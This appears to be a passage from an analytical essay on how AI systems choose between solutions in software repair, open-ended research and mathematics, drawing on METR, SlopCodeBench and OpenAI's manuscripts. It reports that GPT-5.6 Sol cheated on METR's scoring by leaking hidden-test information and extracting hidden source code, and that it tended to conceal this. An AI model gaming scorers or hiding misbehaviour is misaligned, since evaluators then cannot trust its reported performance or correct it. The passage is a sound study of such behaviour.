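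It is also unclear how general the value signals are. Luo and colleagues trained separate probes for the grid and the shop. Xu and colleagues' probe kept some of its accuracy on a second set of mathematics problems, with an AUC of 0.69 compared with 0.66 for question length. But both sets have answers that a program can check, and Xu and colleagues haven't tested the method on open-ended writing, where no clear reward exists.

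Researchers could look for a principle separately from expected success by adapting the test of whether one internal count of assumptions guides a model's choices in several fields. They would use pairs of correct explanations that the model is equally likely to complete without a mistake, make the simpler explanation the longer one in half the pairs, and use NVT to change the count.

If the model's choices shifted towards answers with fewer assumptions while its estimate of success stayed the same, and random changes of the same size had no such effect, the model would be using a standard that applies across those fields. If only changes to the estimate of success affected its choices, the model would be using simplicity only as a sign that an answer is likely to be correct.

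## What systems do at work

People also give models ordinary work, such as repairing software, answering research questions and proving theorems. Some of this work is scored automatically, for example by whether a program passes its tests. The conflict cases here are those where a system can get a high score without doing good work.

### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, a model writes a patch, or change to the code, and an automated grader tests the patch. In the projects themselves, a maintainer also reads each patch and decides whether to merge it into the official code.

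METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four active maintainers from three of these projects to judge 296 patches written by five models. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they weren't told which patches were which. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, so a rejected patch isn't necessarily bad. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34 per cent of the problems, for example, its adjusted score was 50 per cent.

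After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than the automated grader's. About half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

Some of these patches didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code, and the tests missed it. These failures don't show how models choose between valid solutions. The maintainers rejected other patches for code quality, for example because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on almost the same number of problems, 61 and 63 out of 95, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality.

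Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that also works. This probably had little effect on METR's result. The maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those problems.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after a maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the faults, and newer models may do better.

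### Code that has to last

The quality of a patch matters more if its author has to keep building on it. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests agents, which are language models that can use tools over many steps, for example to run programs. It measures how verbose their code becomes and how far its structure deteriorates as they extend their own work. The paper also cites earlier findings that code written by language models tends to contain more duplication, redundant steps and unnecessary conditions than code written by people.

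Suppose two programs calculate postage to ten countries. One looks up the rate in a table and applies a single formula, while the other has a separate block of code for each country. Both give the right prices and pass the same tests. But adding a discount takes one change in the first program and ten in the second, and forgetting one of the ten introduces an error.

Training that rewards a model for passing the tests on one patch at a time would reward these two programs equally. The difference between them matters in a long project, because untidy code makes later changes harder. *SlopCodeBench* cites work by Deng and colleagues, who had agents build on their own code through 98 milestones and saw pass rates fall from 80 to 38 per cent. Poor design and early bugs that the tests missed may each explain part of this fall, and pass rates can't distinguish their effects.

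A model trained on long projects might learn to write simpler code because doing so helps it pass more tests later. It would be treating simplicity as a means to success, much as a short proof can score higher on an accurate estimate of success.

### Exploiting the scorer

A model can sometimes get a high score without solving the task. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If a model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks, its time horizon is four hours. The measure doesn't indicate how long the model itself can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*).

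METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

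The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts. The second column of the table shows why, using a hypothetical model that solves three of ten long tasks, cheats on five and fails two.

| How cheating counts | Success rate of the imaginary model | Sol's estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 3 of 10 (30%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
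| Left out | 3 of 5 (60%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | 8 of 10 (80%) | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. Counting those attempts as failures may underestimate Sol, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't found a way to cheat.

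In these naturally occurring cases, the score conflicted with the purpose of the task, and Sol pursued the score. Eurisko's rule H59 exploited a scorer in much the same way, gaining credit by adding its name to other rules' discoveries. But METR thinks that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model. METR also says that Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour, which suggests that it had some information that the behaviour was not allowed.

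OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### Research on unpublished questions

Open-ended research has no hidden tests to pass. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to give an agent their research question and grade its attempt. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the structure of personas in language models and how to control them. The other was how to detect changes in the character of the data given to a certain kind of model.

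The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate funds for experiments. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. It did all the engineering without human help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing its own computing setup. But the authors scored its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The original authors thought the agent's first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agent went wrong later, when it dropped its more ambitious ideas because of small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. On the persona question, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it wanted could not exist. Viet Nguyen, one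 of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

The agent could send its drafts to a second copy of the model, which saw only the paper and the conference's review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. For example, a human expert complained that the personality traits in the persona paper looked hand-picked, and the agent's final review also called them "hand-picked". But the reviews mixed serious faults with trivial ones, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims.

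The model could therefore apply a written standard to a finished paper, but the result had little effect on what it did next. This resembles the gap between the values that probes can read from a model and the moves it makes. However, Kirgis and colleagues warn that the reviewer may reject everything, since it was tested only on two bad papers. A fair test would also include good papers.

Other explanations don't involve standards of quality. The agent ignored its instructions more as the runs went on, and both papers exceeded the page limit. The task also required a paper, so the agent could not report that it had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the main cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or getting stuck on an early approach.

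The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own methods. Some of the main researchers are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge this could have influenced the study.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made many of the same mistakes but honestly reported a negative result. Sol had cheated on METR's software tasks, so its behavior on one kind of task is a poor guide to its behavior on another. The two settings differ in many ways. For example, a research question has no hidden answer for the model to extract.

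Agents have done better on research with a fixed measure of success. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2026), in which several agents worked on ways to train a stronger model under a weaker model's supervision. The score was the resulting model's performance, and the agents reportedly outperformed a limited human baseline. They didn't have to decide what would count as a good result, because the score defined it.

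### Hundreds of mathematical manuscripts

A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. But Lean checks only whether the proof is correct, not whether it is short or whether the theorem is important.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of these problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. Leech and colleagues put the share with complete Lean proofs at 42 per cent, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it at about a third. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026), and Leech and colleagues count 14 others that needed repairs.

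The most celebrated result is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function and its closely connected subject, the prime numbers. The model's proof, which has a Lean version, shows that the function has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says in Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*.

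An important result shows that a model has good judgement about problems only if the model chose the problem. OpenAI says it gave the model about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model came up with some of the questions itself. These questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and the mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not reply when asked. If the mathematicians are right, this would be some of the best evidence so far that a model can tell which questions are worth asking. To assess it, mathematicians would also need to see the questions the model proposed but nobody published.

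The results are also a selection, because OpenAI decided which ones were significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and the independent panel of mathematicians it consulted has not endorsed them. The 372 problems are about 9 per cent of the 4,000. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, researchers can't tell whether the model succeeded mainly on one kind of problem, such as those that only required combining existing methods.

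Epoch AI avoids part of this difficulty with a benchmark of open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The set is fixed in advance, so failures count as well as successes. However, these problems don't represent all of mathematics.

Mathematicians disagree about how well the manuscripts are written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some as AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Infobae also reports that one mathematician could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields medalists had already warned in an open letter that the rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics.

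The instructions may explain some of the bad writing. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a prompt instructing the model to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem was "open". That line includes no instruction to make the proof short or clear. OpenAI has released the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so it's unclear what instructions the model received for the others.

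### Two proofs of one theorem

The same model had produced a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

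If both proofs are correct, they are a rare example of a system producing two valid solutions to one important problem. Mathematicians could compare them for length, generality and clarity. But nobody has reported why one proof ended up in the paper and the other in Lean, so the comparison wouldn't show whether the model preferred either.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One proves a conjecture about how waves spread, which implies the Kakeya conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Mathematicians value such results because one proof settles several questions. Another result, if correct, refutes a long-standing assumption about how hard certain computing problems are. According to Inc. Russia, three specialists are checking it, including two who helped formulate the assumption in 1999. The last result concerns the mathematical foundations of a theory in physics. OpenAI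 has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it.

Checking whether a proof is correct is rapidly becoming easier. In September, a group of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of code that a computer can check. By November, Anthropic said the same job took 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine. Developers can use such checks to reward models for correct proofs, but no comparable check exists for whether a proof is illuminating or a theorem is worth proving. Models may therefore improve faster at finding valid proofs than at choosing between them.

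### Who chose and who judged

The table compares these cases by who chose the problem and who judged the result.

| Work | Who chose the problem | Who judged the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patches (METR) | People working on or using the software | Tests, then maintainers | About half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge |
| Research papers (Kirgis and colleagues) | The authors of unpublished papers | The same authors | Both rejected |
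| Mathematical manuscripts (Leech and colleagues) | OpenAI, or possibly the model in some cases | OpenAI, with Lean for some proofs; outside checks continue | Claimed progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems |

The mathematical results are the most impressive, but outsiders know the least about how those problems and results were selected. Many of the figures come from OpenAI itself.

None of these studies looked inside the models, so they don't show why a model produced a poor solution when a better one was possible. The model may have lacked a standard, or had one but not applied it. For software, researchers could start to separate these explanations by giving a model the same problem with three different instructions. They could ask only for a patch that passes the tests, ask for one that a maintainer would merge, or ask for one that a maintainer would merge and also list the project's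 conventions.

If the second instruction improved the patches as much as the third, the model must already have learned roughly what maintainers want. If only the third helped, the model probably lacked information about the project's conventions. If neither helped, the model might still be able to identify a better patch when shown one beside its own, which researchers could test separately.
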